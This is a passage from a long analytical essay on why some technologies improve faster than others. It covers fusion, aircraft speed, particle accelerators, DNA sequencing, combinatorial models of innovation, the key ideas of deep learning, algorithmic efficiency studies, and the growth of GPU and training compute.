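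This contrast is central to Funk's book *Technology Change and the Rise of New Industries* (2013). He argued that the fastest-improving technologies mostly benefit from being made smaller, as chips and magnetic storage do. Engines, furnaces and ships benefit from being made larger, but they soon become too big to build or use. The four fast technologies in Farmer and Lafond's cost records, from hard disks to DNA sequencing, fit his account because all four gained from packing more into a smaller space.

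Scaling probably explains only part of the low β for chips. Bloom and colleagues counted transistors, and the number that fit in a given area rises with the square of the reduction in their width. With A = 2 and γd = 1, β would be 0.5, still more than twice their estimate. The rest of the difference could come from larger chips, better-than-random research or errors in measuring effort.

Chips also have fewer interactions between their parts than machines that handle a lot of power. *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) gives the engineer Daniel Whitney's explanation. In high-power machines, parts must match one another electrically or mechanically to transfer power efficiently, so changing one means changing its neighbors. High power also produces heat and other side effects, and weight limits force designers to give one part several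 jobs. Chips process information at very low power, and designers can isolate their parts.

Basnet and Magee tested the effect of interactions using the 100 most-cited patents in each of 27 domains. From a sample of patents, they identified six words that usually signal conflicts between parts: *prevent*, *undesirable*, *requirement*, *fail*, *disadvantage* and *overcome*. They counted these words per 100,000 words of text and compared the inverse of the count with measured improvement rates. The correlation was 0.56, which accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates. Aircraft had the highest count.

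Counting six words is a crude way to measure engineering complexity. CT and MRI scanners had some of the lowest counts, although they are complex machines. The result is still evidence that interactions slow progress, but scaling, money and measurement error could account for most of the variation.

In Basnet and Magee's model, growth can also start slowly because there are too few basic ideas to combine. New ideas come from combining old ones, and no combination can use the same basic idea twice. Five basic ideas allow only 31 combinations, while 20 allow more than a million. In simulations that began with five basic ideas and gained new ones slowly, inventors kept running out of combinations. The pool of ideas grew by about 4% to 6% per step, compared with 12% in most other runs. Growth resumed each time science supplied a new basic idea. But nobody can count basic ideas in the real world,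 and Basnet and Magee chose many of the simulation's values for convenience.

They also conclude that the amount of effort in a domain has little effect on how fast it improves, based on Benson and Magee's earlier finding that domains with more patents do not improve faster. This does not contradict the need for growing effort, since a patent count measures the size of the effort rather than its growth rate.

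### Three fields that slowed or stopped

Fusion, aircraft speed and particle accelerators all improved for decades and then slowed or stopped. Of the three, fusion came closest to improving as fast as chips. A fusion reactor joins light atomic nuclei in a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from the nuclei. Physicists track progress with the triple product, the plasma's density multiplied by its temperature and by how long it holds its energy.

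According to *Fusion Energy*, by ITER, the international project building a reactor in France, research has improved key measures of fusion performance 10,000-fold over 60 years. Tokamaks, which use magnets to hold the plasma in a ring, produced most of that gain between a Soviet breakthrough in 1968 and the records of the mid-1990s. If nearly all the gain came in those 28 years, k was about 0.33 and the triple product doubled about every two years. Fusion physicists often quote a doubling time of 1.8 years, which would put k slightly above the rate for integrated circuits.

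Tokamaks have not broken their records for the triple product or for energy gain, the ratio of fusion energy to heating energy, since the 1990s. Wurzel and Hsu (2025) report in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* that the American tokamak TFTR still held the triple-product record with a result from 1996. The European tokamak JET set the energy-gain record in 1997. ITER has instead credited the triple-product record to Japan's JT-60, which also peaked in the 1990s. An older ITER page gave a 10,000-fold improvement over 50 years, and the newer page gives the same improvement over 60 years.

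The main cause was the size of the next machine. Larger tokamaks work better because heat takes longer to escape from a larger plasma. But by then, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fusion Power*, the cost and complexity were so great that countries could only proceed by working together. Governments signed the agreement to build ITER in 2006, and the project's 2024 schedule has research starting in 2034. The field has spent decades preparing one very large machine instead of building a new one every few years.

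Laser fusion has continued to advance. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California uses lasers to compress a small pellet of fuel. In December 2022, a pellet first released more energy than the lasers delivered, 1.5 times as much, and the ratio reached 4.13 in April 2025. These ratios leave out most of the electricity needed to run the lasers. The triple product doesn't reflect this progress, since it falls in NIF's best experiments, where the burning fuel flies apart sooner.

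In 2025, Germany's Wendelstein 7-X, a twisted-ring design called a stellarator, also set a triple-product record for long-lasting plasmas (All About Industries, 2025). Funding is growing again too. Private fusion companies raised $4.5 billion in the year to July 2026, nearly a third of all they had raised, according to industry figures cited by the World Nuclear Association.

Aircraft speed never grew fast by the definition used here. The official record rose from 41 kilometers an hour in 1906 to 3,332 in 1965, which gives a k of about 0.074 and a doubling every nine years. The American SR-71 spy plane raised the record another 6% in 1976, and no piloted jet has beaten it. Rocket planes went faster, but their record dates from the 1960s.

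The cause was partly physical. At a given altitude, the power needed to overcome air resistance rises with at least the cube of speed, so flying twice as fast takes at least eight times the power. Resistance rises even more steeply near the speed of sound. Above about three times that speed, friction and compressed air make an aircraft so hot that Lockheed built the SR-71 mostly from titanium.

There was also little demand for more speed. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned a lot of fuel and only 14 entered airline service. In 1973, the United States had banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Airlines preferred cheaper flights, and modern airliners fly no faster than those of around 1960. Engineers kept improving aircraft, but mainly in fuel use, safety and cost.

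Particle accelerators kept growing for longer. In 1932, Ernest Lawrence's cyclotron at Berkeley accelerated protons to about a million electronvolts, a unit of energy. By 1987, the Tevatron near Chicago collided particles at 1.8 trillion electronvolts, so energy had grown with a k of about 0.26. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in Geneva reached 13.6 trillion in 2022, which implies a k of only 0.06 after 1987.

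A well-known chart by the physicist Stanley Livingston shows faster growth, with energy rising tenfold about every six years (k = 0.38). But later versions convert the energy of colliding beams into the much higher energy a single beam would need to produce the same collisions with a stationary target. This single-beam energy rises with the square of the collision energy, so part of the faster growth comes from the choice of measure.

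Accelerator builders kept up the pace by switching to a new type of machine whenever the old one reached its limits. The last big step was to collide two beams head-on. After that, the energy of a proton collider depended mainly on the strength of its magnets and the length of its ring. The LHC's magnets are about twice as strong as the Tevatron's, and its ring is more than four times as long. The United States spent about $2 billion building an 87-kilometer ring in Texas before Congress canceled it in 1993, when the estimated final cost had passed $11 billion. Higher energies brought in no paying customers, so each larger machine depended on governments agreeing to spend more.

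| Measure | Main period of growth | k in that period | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokamak triple product | 1968–1996 | About 0.33 | No new tokamak record by August 2025 |
| Aircraft speed record | 1906–1965 | 0.074 | A 6% gain in 1976, then none |
| Accelerator collision energy | 1932–1987 | 0.26 | k of 0.06 to 2022 |

These figures measure total performance, not performance per dollar, so part of the growth came from larger budgets. That made the growth vulnerable to a slowdown, because budgets could not keep multiplying once a single machine cost billions.

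### DNA sequencing

DNA sequencing had cheaper experiments and many more buyers. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001, $7 million in October 2007, under $8,000 in October 2011 and $525 in 2022. The cost fell about 180,000-fold in 21 years, compared with the roughly 2,000-fold it would have fallen at the rate of integrated circuits.

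The rate was about 0.43 from 2001 to 2007, 1.7 over the next four years and 0.25 after that. The burst came with a new sequencing method. Older machines read each DNA fragment in its own thin tube, with at most a few hundred tubes running at once. The new ones fixed millions of fragments to a small surface, added chemicals that made each DNA letter glow, and photographed the whole surface after each step, so each photograph captured one letter from every fragment.

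This design had both advantages described above. The machines gained from miniaturization because packing the fragments more tightly gave more data for the same chemicals. The fragments also hardly affected one another, which probably kept d low. The patent test provides no evidence on this, because Basnet and Magee excluded sequencing after finding that chemical formulas in its patents distorted the word count.

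The US government began funding work toward a $1,000 genome in 2004, before there was a large market for sequencing. The Human Genome Project had already created a community of experts and a reference genome, which made it easier to put short DNA fragments in order. Sequencing companies could also buy cameras and computers that other industries had already made cheap. As prices fell, hospitals and many more laboratories became customers. The later slowdown is harder to explain, although Illumina dominated the market for much of that period and had little reason to cut prices.

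### Cases the model does not explain

The original design-complexity model has trouble explaining both sequencing and the switch from mechanical to electronic computers in the 1940s. The model keeps d fixed, so k could have risen only if effort had suddenly grown much faster. McNerney and colleagues suggest extending the model so that a new design can have a lower d, which would account for both cases. But unless someone measures d before and after the change, this explanation could fit almost any acceleration.

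Fusion and accelerators improved faster than the model suggests for high-power machines full of interacting parts. Growing budgets are one reason. Another, in fusion, is that progress is measured by the triple product of density, temperature and confinement time, so their growth rates add together. If each had improved by 11% a year, the triple product would have improved by 33%.

The model also cannot explain why aircraft speed records stopped within about ten years after six decades of steady growth. It can explain why progress becomes expensive, but in the model progress only slows and never stops, because a part's cost can always move closer to zero. The model includes no physical barriers, and its customers never lose interest in further gains.

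The rising cost of American nuclear power is a more basic problem for the model, which cannot produce a lasting increase in cost because inventors reject every change that makes a cluster more expensive. Real builders cannot always reject such changes. Regulators can require a more expensive design, and construction companies can lose skilled workers when orders stop coming.

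## Accumulated ideas and when they became useful

The design-complexity model doesn't explain why a field would stay slow for decades and then speed up. A growing stock of ideas could explain this in two ways. Inventors can combine old ideas into new ones, as in Basnet and Magee's model, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. Ideas can also go unused until something else, such as a faster computer, makes them useful. AI shows signs of both, but the evidence for the second is stronger.

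### The adjacent possible

"The adjacent possible" is the biologist Stuart Kauffman's name for everything that is one step away from what already exists. The Space Shuttle, for example, was out of reach until somebody had built rockets. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, turned the idea into the TAP equation, named after the theory of the adjacent possible. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, write it as

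M(t+1) = (1 − μ) · M(t) + Σ α_i · C(M(t), i)

M(t) is the number of items (tools, inventions or ideas) at step t, and μ is the fraction that falls out of use at each step. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of M, so C(4, 2) is 6. The success rate α_i is the share of those combinations that produce something new. It usually gets smaller as i rises, since five things are harder to combine than two. The Σ adds the terms from i = 2 to i = M(t).

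Suppose every combination works (α_i = 1) and nothing falls out of use. Two items make one pair, which brings the total to three. Three items make three pairs and one triple, for a total of seven. Seven items make 120 combinations, for a total of 127. The next step brings the total to about 10^38.

With a lower success rate, the total stays nearly flat for a long time before it takes off. If only 1% of combinations work, the first step adds a hundredth of an item, and the third item takes more than 50 steps to arrive. But each new item at least doubles the number of possible combinations, so the next one takes at most half as long. The total passes ten billion at step 85. The curve bends upward without a breakthrough, new money or any other change from outside the model.

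In Cortês and colleagues' simulation, growth takes off much sooner when the initial stock of items is larger. When one combination in 10,000 works, the stock takes 7,800 steps to pass ten billion items if it starts with two, but only 20 steps if it starts with ten.

Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, built a version in which new items arrive at random. In their worked example, the success rate is 0.01 for a single item, 0.01² for a pair and so on, and ten items lead to an explosion after 242 units of time on average, with a standard deviation of only 12. Anyone who knew the rates could therefore predict the date quite well. The rates would have to be accurate, though, because replacing 0.01 with 0.02 in their formula cuts the average wait to about 89.

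### What the equation gets wrong

Steel and colleagues proved that in the TAP model, if items never fall out of use, their number becomes infinite within a finite time. If items can disappear, either they all die out or their number explodes in the same way, and real technologies do neither. An exponential takeoff is also much milder than a TAP explosion, because its growth rate rises and then holds steady instead of rising without limit.

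The equation also has technical faults. It produces fractions of items and counts the same combinations again at every step. Removing the repeats hardly helps, because the number of items still goes from 2 to 3, 6, 59 and then 6 × 10^17. Andrecut (2023) also notes in *Reaction Diffusion TAP* that researchers have had to ignore combinations of more than four items because the numbers soon get too large to compute.

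The more serious fault of the earlier model is that invention uses up no resources. Andrecut adds a limited supply of resources that inventors use up, and a ceiling on the number of items. The new model produces a steep rise, repeated booms and busts, or a collapse, depending on how quickly the resources grow back. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016) changes a different assumption. In one of its models, inventors soon stop using an invention once enough newer ones exist. Growth is faster than exponential at first but becomes linear, with the same number of new inventions every year. An explosion remains possible if old inventions always have some chance of being reused.

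The parameters are also very hard to measure. Anyone using the equation must decide what counts as one item, how many items there were at the start, how fast they disappear and how often combinations of each size succeed. These choices let the equation fit many curves that stay flat and then shoot up. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) mentions models of this kind for both world population and economic output. But a larger population could produce more inventions without any combinatorial effect, so a good fit is weak evidence for the theory.

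Cortês and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict the timing of an explosion before it has begun. In one variant of their model, where items also improve individually, growth is almost perfectly exponential until combinations take over around step 210. Individual combinations may be easier to foresee. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) found statistical signs of new technology combinations in patent language up to two decades ahead, but only by analyzing all patents together.

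Long waits followed by bursts can occur without an explosion. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) models inventors who improve a design one component at a time. Each success moves the search to a new component with fresh room for improvement, so records come in clusters.

The TAP equation also treats all items as equally valuable, and it counts them instead of measuring performance. Benson found that domains with more patents do not improve faster, so the number of items should not be treated as a measure of performance. Applying the theory to AI requires looking at how useful particular ideas were at different times.

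### The main ideas behind modern AI

Backpropagation calculates how each parameter affects a network's error in a single backward pass through the layers, which takes about twice as much computation as running the network forward. Finding this out by changing one parameter at a time and rerunning the network would take a billion runs for a billion parameters. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish mathematician, published the underlying method in 1970. Lecture notes from UOIT, a Canadian university, credit Paul Werbos with applying it to neural networks in 1982. A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation popular among researchers.

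A convolutional network applies the same small set of parameters to every patch of an image. Once it learns to detect an edge in one corner, it can do so everywhere, so it needs far fewer parameters. Kunihiko Fukushima built a forerunner, the Neocognitron, in 1980. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, LeCun (1989) trained a convolutional network with backpropagation on digits from American zip codes. The network had a 1% error rate when allowed to reject about 9% of the digits as too hard. Banks used similar networks to read checks in the 1990s, but most computer vision researchers used other methods until AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

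Early networks for sequences such as text and speech had trouble learning connections between distant words because the error signal shrank as it passed back through each step. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber's long short-term memory network (LSTM), published in 1997, has a protected memory, with adjustable gates that control what enters, stays and leaves. Google was using LSTMs for speech recognition by 2015 and for translation by 2016.

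LSTM translation models originally had to compress each sentence into one fixed-size list of numbers. Attention, which Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced for translation in 2014, lets the network draw on every word of the original sentence and give more weight to the relevant ones. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. It uses attention without the LSTM's step-by-step memory, so during training it can process all the tokens in a passage at once. This suits GPUs much better than processing one token at a time, as an LSTM does.

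The table gives approximate waits between publication and wide use in commercial products.

| Idea | Published | What it made possible | Wide use | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1982 for neural networks | Training many layers together | After 2012 | 30 years |
| Convolutional networks | 1989 with backpropagation | Recognizing images with few parameters | After 2012 | 23 years |
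| LSTM | 1997 | Learning from long sequences | 2015–2016 | 18 years |
| Attention | 2014 | Translating long sentences well | 2016 | 2 years |
| Transformer | 2017 | Training on whole passages in parallel | 2019, in Google Search | 2 years |

In *Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber (2020) argues that his laboratory in Munich published many of the field's other central ideas in 1990 and 1991, about 30 years before they were widely used. He is claiming credit for his own group, and researchers dispute how closely some of the early versions resemble the modern ones, but several long delays between publication and wide use are beyond dispute.

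The waits become much shorter after 2012, as we would expect if a shortage of something else had held up the older ideas. But part of this pattern is an artifact. An idea from 2014 cannot yet have waited 30 years, so the table is missing any recent idea that will become important in the 2040s.

Some ideas also became useful only after other ideas were developed. The 2017 transformer combined attention with residual connections (2015), which let signals skip over layers, and with a 2016 method for keeping the numbers inside a network in a steady range. Its designers trained it with Adam, an improved way of adjusting parameters from 2014. Nobody could have built this particular design in 1997. This is an example of the adjacent possible, though on a far smaller scale than in the TAP equation.

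Hardware had limited the field from the start. The adjustable weights of the perceptron, a neural network of the late 1950s, were electrical resistors turned by motors (LeCun, 2019, *Deep Learning Hardware*), so adding weights meant adding motors.

### Modern methods on a 1989 network

In March 2022, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, tested how much 33 years of ideas would have helped LeCun's digit reader. Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) adapted the exercise for students. The original network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images, each 16 pixels square. Training it took roughly 6 × 10^10 operations, which ran in three days on a workstation and in 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

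He rebuilt the network, then added modern methods one after another while keeping its size the same. The table shows how many of 2,007 test digits each version got wrong.

| Version | Training images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1989 | 7,291 | 102 | 5.0% |
| Karpathy's copy | 7,291 | 82 | 4.1% |
| Plus a modern measure of error | 7,291 | 87 | 4.4% |
| Plus a modern version of Adam | 7,291 | 72 | 3.6% |
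| Plus slightly shifted images | 7,291 | 43 | 2.2% |
| Plus dropout and a simpler rule in each layer | 7,291 | 32 | 1.6% |
| Copy with more data only | 50,000 | 54 | 2.7% |
| All the changes and more data | 50,000 | 24 | 1.2% |

Modern methods cut the errors by about 60%, from 82 to 32. Most of the gain came from two ways of coping with scarce data. Shifting each image by up to a pixel creates extra examples, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, which makes memorizing the examples harder. Using seven times as much real data, with no new ideas, cut the errors by about a third.

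These methods also needed more compute. The version with 32 errors took nearly four times as much training as the copy, which would have meant almost 12 days in 1989. Karpathy then ran out of ideas that helped. Residual connections and several other later inventions matter mainly in much larger networks. He also tried a tiny image transformer with about as many parameters as the 1989 network, but it did worse than the convolutional design. He concluded that anyone taking modern knowledge back to 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer.

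The experiment has some weaknesses. The original images appear to be lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from a later collection, which may be easier to read. He also checked each change against the test digits, which probably inflates the final score. And the network already read 95% of digits correctly before the changes, so there was less room for improvement than there would be on a harder task.

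### Which ideas made language models more efficient

In a 2024 study of hundreds of past models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct that gain from the contributions of individual ideas in language models.

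The first experiments were ablations on a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Researchers removed or reversed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. No single improvement reduced the compute needed by as much as a factor of two. Moving the step that keeps numbers in a steady range earlier in each layer reduced it by a factor of 1.87, replacing an older optimizer with Adam by 1.67, and a newer way of representing word order by 1.44. Different schedules for shrinking the parameter adjustments during training made less than 5% difference.

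The separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, multiply to 21.7-fold. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer directly with an LSTM, they found only a 7.9-fold gain. They suspect that removing one part from a modern model exaggerates that part's importance, much as a Model T engine would do worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Including published estimates for better data, tokenizers and other things they had not tested brought the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times too small.

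Next they trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, all with fewer than 30 million parameters, to see whether compute affected the gap. The results closely followed two curves:

transformer: excess error = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

LSTM: excess error = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

C is training compute. Excess error is the model's error minus 1.9, which is an estimate of the error no model could remove because text is not fully predictable. The transformer's error falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. Given the two exponents, the transformer's advantage should nearly double with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

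In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of excess error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves gives a factor of about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. At 2023 levels, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, even an early version of the transformer would be 352 times as efficient as the LSTM.

The Chinchilla rule of 2022, which corrected how developers divided compute between larger models and more data, also became more valuable as compute increased. The table divides the reconstructed gain into shares of its logarithm, because the gains multiply.

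| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of gain | Larger gain with more compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% | Yes |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | 16% | Yes |
| Other changes included | 2.6-fold | 12% | Little or no sign of it |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100% | |

Two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. That gain is still 6.5 times smaller than the original estimate. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, many small improvements or errors in their own curves could explain the gap.

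The result complicates any comparison between AI and other technologies. A 3,360-fold gain in 11 years is an improvement rate of about 0.74, twice that of integrated circuits. But at 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at only about 20-fold, a rate of 0.27, which is too slow to count as fast growth. AI's efficiency grew quickly partly because developers kept spending more on compute, so the rate does not separate the effects of ideas and spending as cleanly as watts per dollar does for solar panels.

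### How far to trust the reconstruction

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the study extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of compute, so small errors in the exponents greatly affect the result. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured error at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might scale better than the curve suggests.

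The study did not experiment with training data, which may have mattered more than any later change to the models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 operations per model. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold, and better model designs improved it 3.7-fold. Their 2019 design was already a transformer, so the smaller gain from design fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that later changes added little in small models. Patel and Han think those changes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible without breakdowns, a benefit that an experiment on small models cannot measure.

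The estimated share of scale-dependent ideas could also be too low. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies in which the gain grows with compute. The gain is sevenfold at 10^22 operations in one study and 20-fold at 10^20 in the other, so its size is very uncertain. Researchers proposed mixtures of experts in 1991. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the most useful innovations in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, also worked best at large scale.

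None of this looks much like a combinatorial explosion. In the TAP equation, growth comes from an ever larger number of new items, but in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, one change accounts for 72% of the gain, and improvements produce a smaller gain together than their separate values imply.

### Ideas that came too early

If an idea's value depends on compute, someone can discover it and reasonably discard it. Gundlach and colleagues' curves for the LSTM and the transformer cross at about 10^13 operations, below which the LSTM would do better. The crossing point is extrapolated from experiments that used far more compute, so its exact value means little. Still, LeCun's 1989 network used less than a hundredth of that compute, and Karpathy's tiny transformer performed worse than it did. A researcher who had invented the transformer in 1989 could have tested it fairly, found it worse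 than existing networks and dropped it.

The Chinchilla rule may be a milder example. Developers followed a less efficient rule from 2020 to 2022, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that this made little difference until models became very large, which would mean the correction came soon after it began to matter. Finding the Chinchilla rule also required many expensive training runs.

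Growing compute also makes such ideas harder to miss. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would then beat an LSTM by perhaps 100-fold. A researcher might need good judgment and careful tuning to notice the advantage in a small experiment, but it would be obvious in a large one. Several groups would therefore be more likely to find the same idea at around the same time.

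A lack of compute does not explain every delay. Training on shifted images and using dropout would have improved the digit reader in 1989, and a workstation of the time could have run both. But each training run would have taken almost 12 days, so one machine could have tested only about 30 variations a year, while Karpathy's laptop could test one in about six minutes.

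## Chips and the money spent on them

Karpathy's laptop trained the 1989 network nearly 3,000 times as fast as the original workstation, mostly because the laptop's transistors were far smaller. But from about 2010, the compute used to train AI models grew much faster than chips improved. Researchers had moved to a different kind of chip, and companies later began spending far more on training.

### Smaller transistors

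Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. A factory makes all the transistors on a silicon wafer together, so the cost of the wafer depends more on its area than on how many transistors it holds. If twice as many fit in the same area, each one costs about half as much.

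Smaller transistors also used to run faster without making the chip hotter. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor, s. It can switch s times as fast, and its power use is proportional to

C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the switching frequency. C falls by a factor of s, V² falls by s² and f rises by s, so each transistor uses s² times less power. Since s² times as many transistors now fit in the same area, the heat per area stays the same. With s = 1.4, about one generation of chips, engineers got twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, for the same heat.

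This stopped working around 2005, because transistors leak too much current when the voltage gets very low. Clock speeds leveled off at a few billion cycles a second. Transistors kept shrinking, but designers used the extra ones to do more calculations at once. Programs in which each step depends on the one before gained little from the extra transistors.

### Why training suits graphics processors

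Neural networks gained a lot from chips that do many calculations at once, because most of a network's calculations don't depend on one another. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications, and none needs the result of another. Training programs also process examples in batches, so with a batch of 100, the chip can use each parameter 100 times without fetching it from memory for every example.

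Central processing units (CPUs), the main chips in ordinary computers, are built to run complicated instructions in sequence. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) explains that data has to pass through a single channel between the CPU and its memory, which slowed the large matrix multiplications in neural networks. She cites essays from the early 1980s in which researchers were already calling for machines that could do huge numbers of calculations in parallel.

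Video games created a mass market for chips that do many calculations at once. A game has to calculate the colors of about a million pixels dozens of times a second, and most pixels can be calculated separately. GPUs therefore have many small execution units that draw different parts of the screen at the same time.

Early graphics chips could perform only a fixed set of operations. Around 2001, they began to run programmable shaders, short programs that control how each part of an image looks (Peddie, 2026, *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing*). Scientists realized they could use shaders for other calculations. They stored their numbers as the colors of an image, had the chip draw a new image using the arithmetic they wanted, and read the answers from the new image's colors.

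### CUDA and the first networks on GPUs

In 2006, Nvidia announced CUDA, which let programmers write ordinary code for its GPUs instead of having to express their computations as graphics operations. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was thinking of uses such as weather simulation and oil exploration, not neural networks.

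Investors saw CUDA as a large expense for a small market. Nvidia's share price had fallen 70% by the end of 2008, although the financial crisis was partly to blame. CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years. In 2009, Geoffrey Hinton's group used CUDA to train a speech-recognition network, and he told about a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia cards. Nvidia then refused his request for a free one.

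Researchers were running neural networks on GPUs before CUDA existed. In 2004, Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung reported a 20-fold speed-up for a network that found text in images. In 2006, Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues at Microsoft sped up the training of convolutional networks three- to four-fold. In 2009, Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng reported a speed-up of up to 70-fold, which cut the training time of a network with 100 million parameters from several weeks to about a day. In 2010, Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland sped up backpropagation about 40-fold. Their plain, large network misread 0.35% of the digits on a standard test, a record at the time.

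Some of these speed-ups look large because the CPU programs were slow. In 2010, Intel engineers tuned 14 kinds of calculation for both types of chip and found GPUs only 2.5 times as fast on average, though Intel sells CPUs and so had an interest in that result. *Understanding AI* puts the advantage of the two GPUs that trained AlexNet at "hundreds of times", but each could do at most about 1.6 trillion operations a second, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 trillion for a good desktop CPU. With equally good programs, the gap would have been closer to tenfold per chip. Moore's law would take more than six years to produce even a tenfold speed-up, and about twelve to produce a 70-fold one.

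### The record of training compute

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022 and found that it began growing much faster around 2010.

| Models | Period | Doubling time | Likely range | k per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 17–29 months | 0.39 |
| Regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4–9 months | 1.46 |
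| Large-scale | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 8–17 months | 0.84 |

Training compute went through a takeoff rather than a discontinuity, since there was no sudden jump. These findings hardly change if the second period starts in 2012 instead. The earlier trend roughly matches Moore's law, as we would expect if chips had improved while developers' budgets stayed about the same. AI's compute had thus been growing exponentially for decades while its results came slowly and irregularly.

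The early trend is based on only 19 systems, about one every three years. The large-scale models begin in late 2015 with AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, but Sevilla and colleagues are not confident that these models form a separate trend.

A few uncertain estimates can considerably change the measured growth rate of training compute. One earlier analysis found that compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, while another found a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020. The second analysis estimated that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much training compute as the Go program AlphaGo Zero, but in Epoch AI's newer table the ratio is nearly 500. The apparent slowdown was probably due to an error in estimating a single model's compute.

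More recent data from Epoch AI show training compute still growing rapidly, by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. For the leading language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives fivefold annual growth since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run Epoch AI had identified by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly a billion times AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17.

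Pretraining is the main stage in which a language model learns from text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a pause in the growth of the largest pretraining runs. Companies had run short of GPUs and found cheaper ways to improve their models.

### Cheaper chips, more chips and longer training

Moore's law could have produced only a tiny part of that billionfold increase. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, compute per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. At that rate, AlexNet's budget would have bought 35 times as much compute by July 2025, when Grok 4 came out. That is slightly too little to train GPT-1, the small language model OpenAI released in 2018. The same budget would not pay for GPT-3 until about 2060. Even if compute per dollar had doubled every two years, the increase by 2025 would have been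 only 84-fold.

Epoch AI divides the growth since 2018 into three parts, again as shares of its logarithm.

| Source of growth | Increase per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | About 27% |
| More chips | 1.69-fold | About 40% |
| Longer training | 1.53-fold | About 33% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6-fold a year, somewhat below the measured 4.2-fold, because some models are missing one or more of the figures.

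The price of Nvidia's leading AI chip rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022, but the newer chip did 17 times as much computation per dollar. Some gains came from using less precise numbers. Halving the bits per number roughly doubles a chip's speed, and AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower, so this source of growth is nearly used up.

According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about 78% of the growth in compute. The remaining growth, about 1.4-fold a year, is close to the 49% annual improvement in AI chips' performance per dollar since 2023. That improvement corresponds to a k of 0.40, just above the threshold for fast growth. Spending has grown about three times as fast on the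 same scale.

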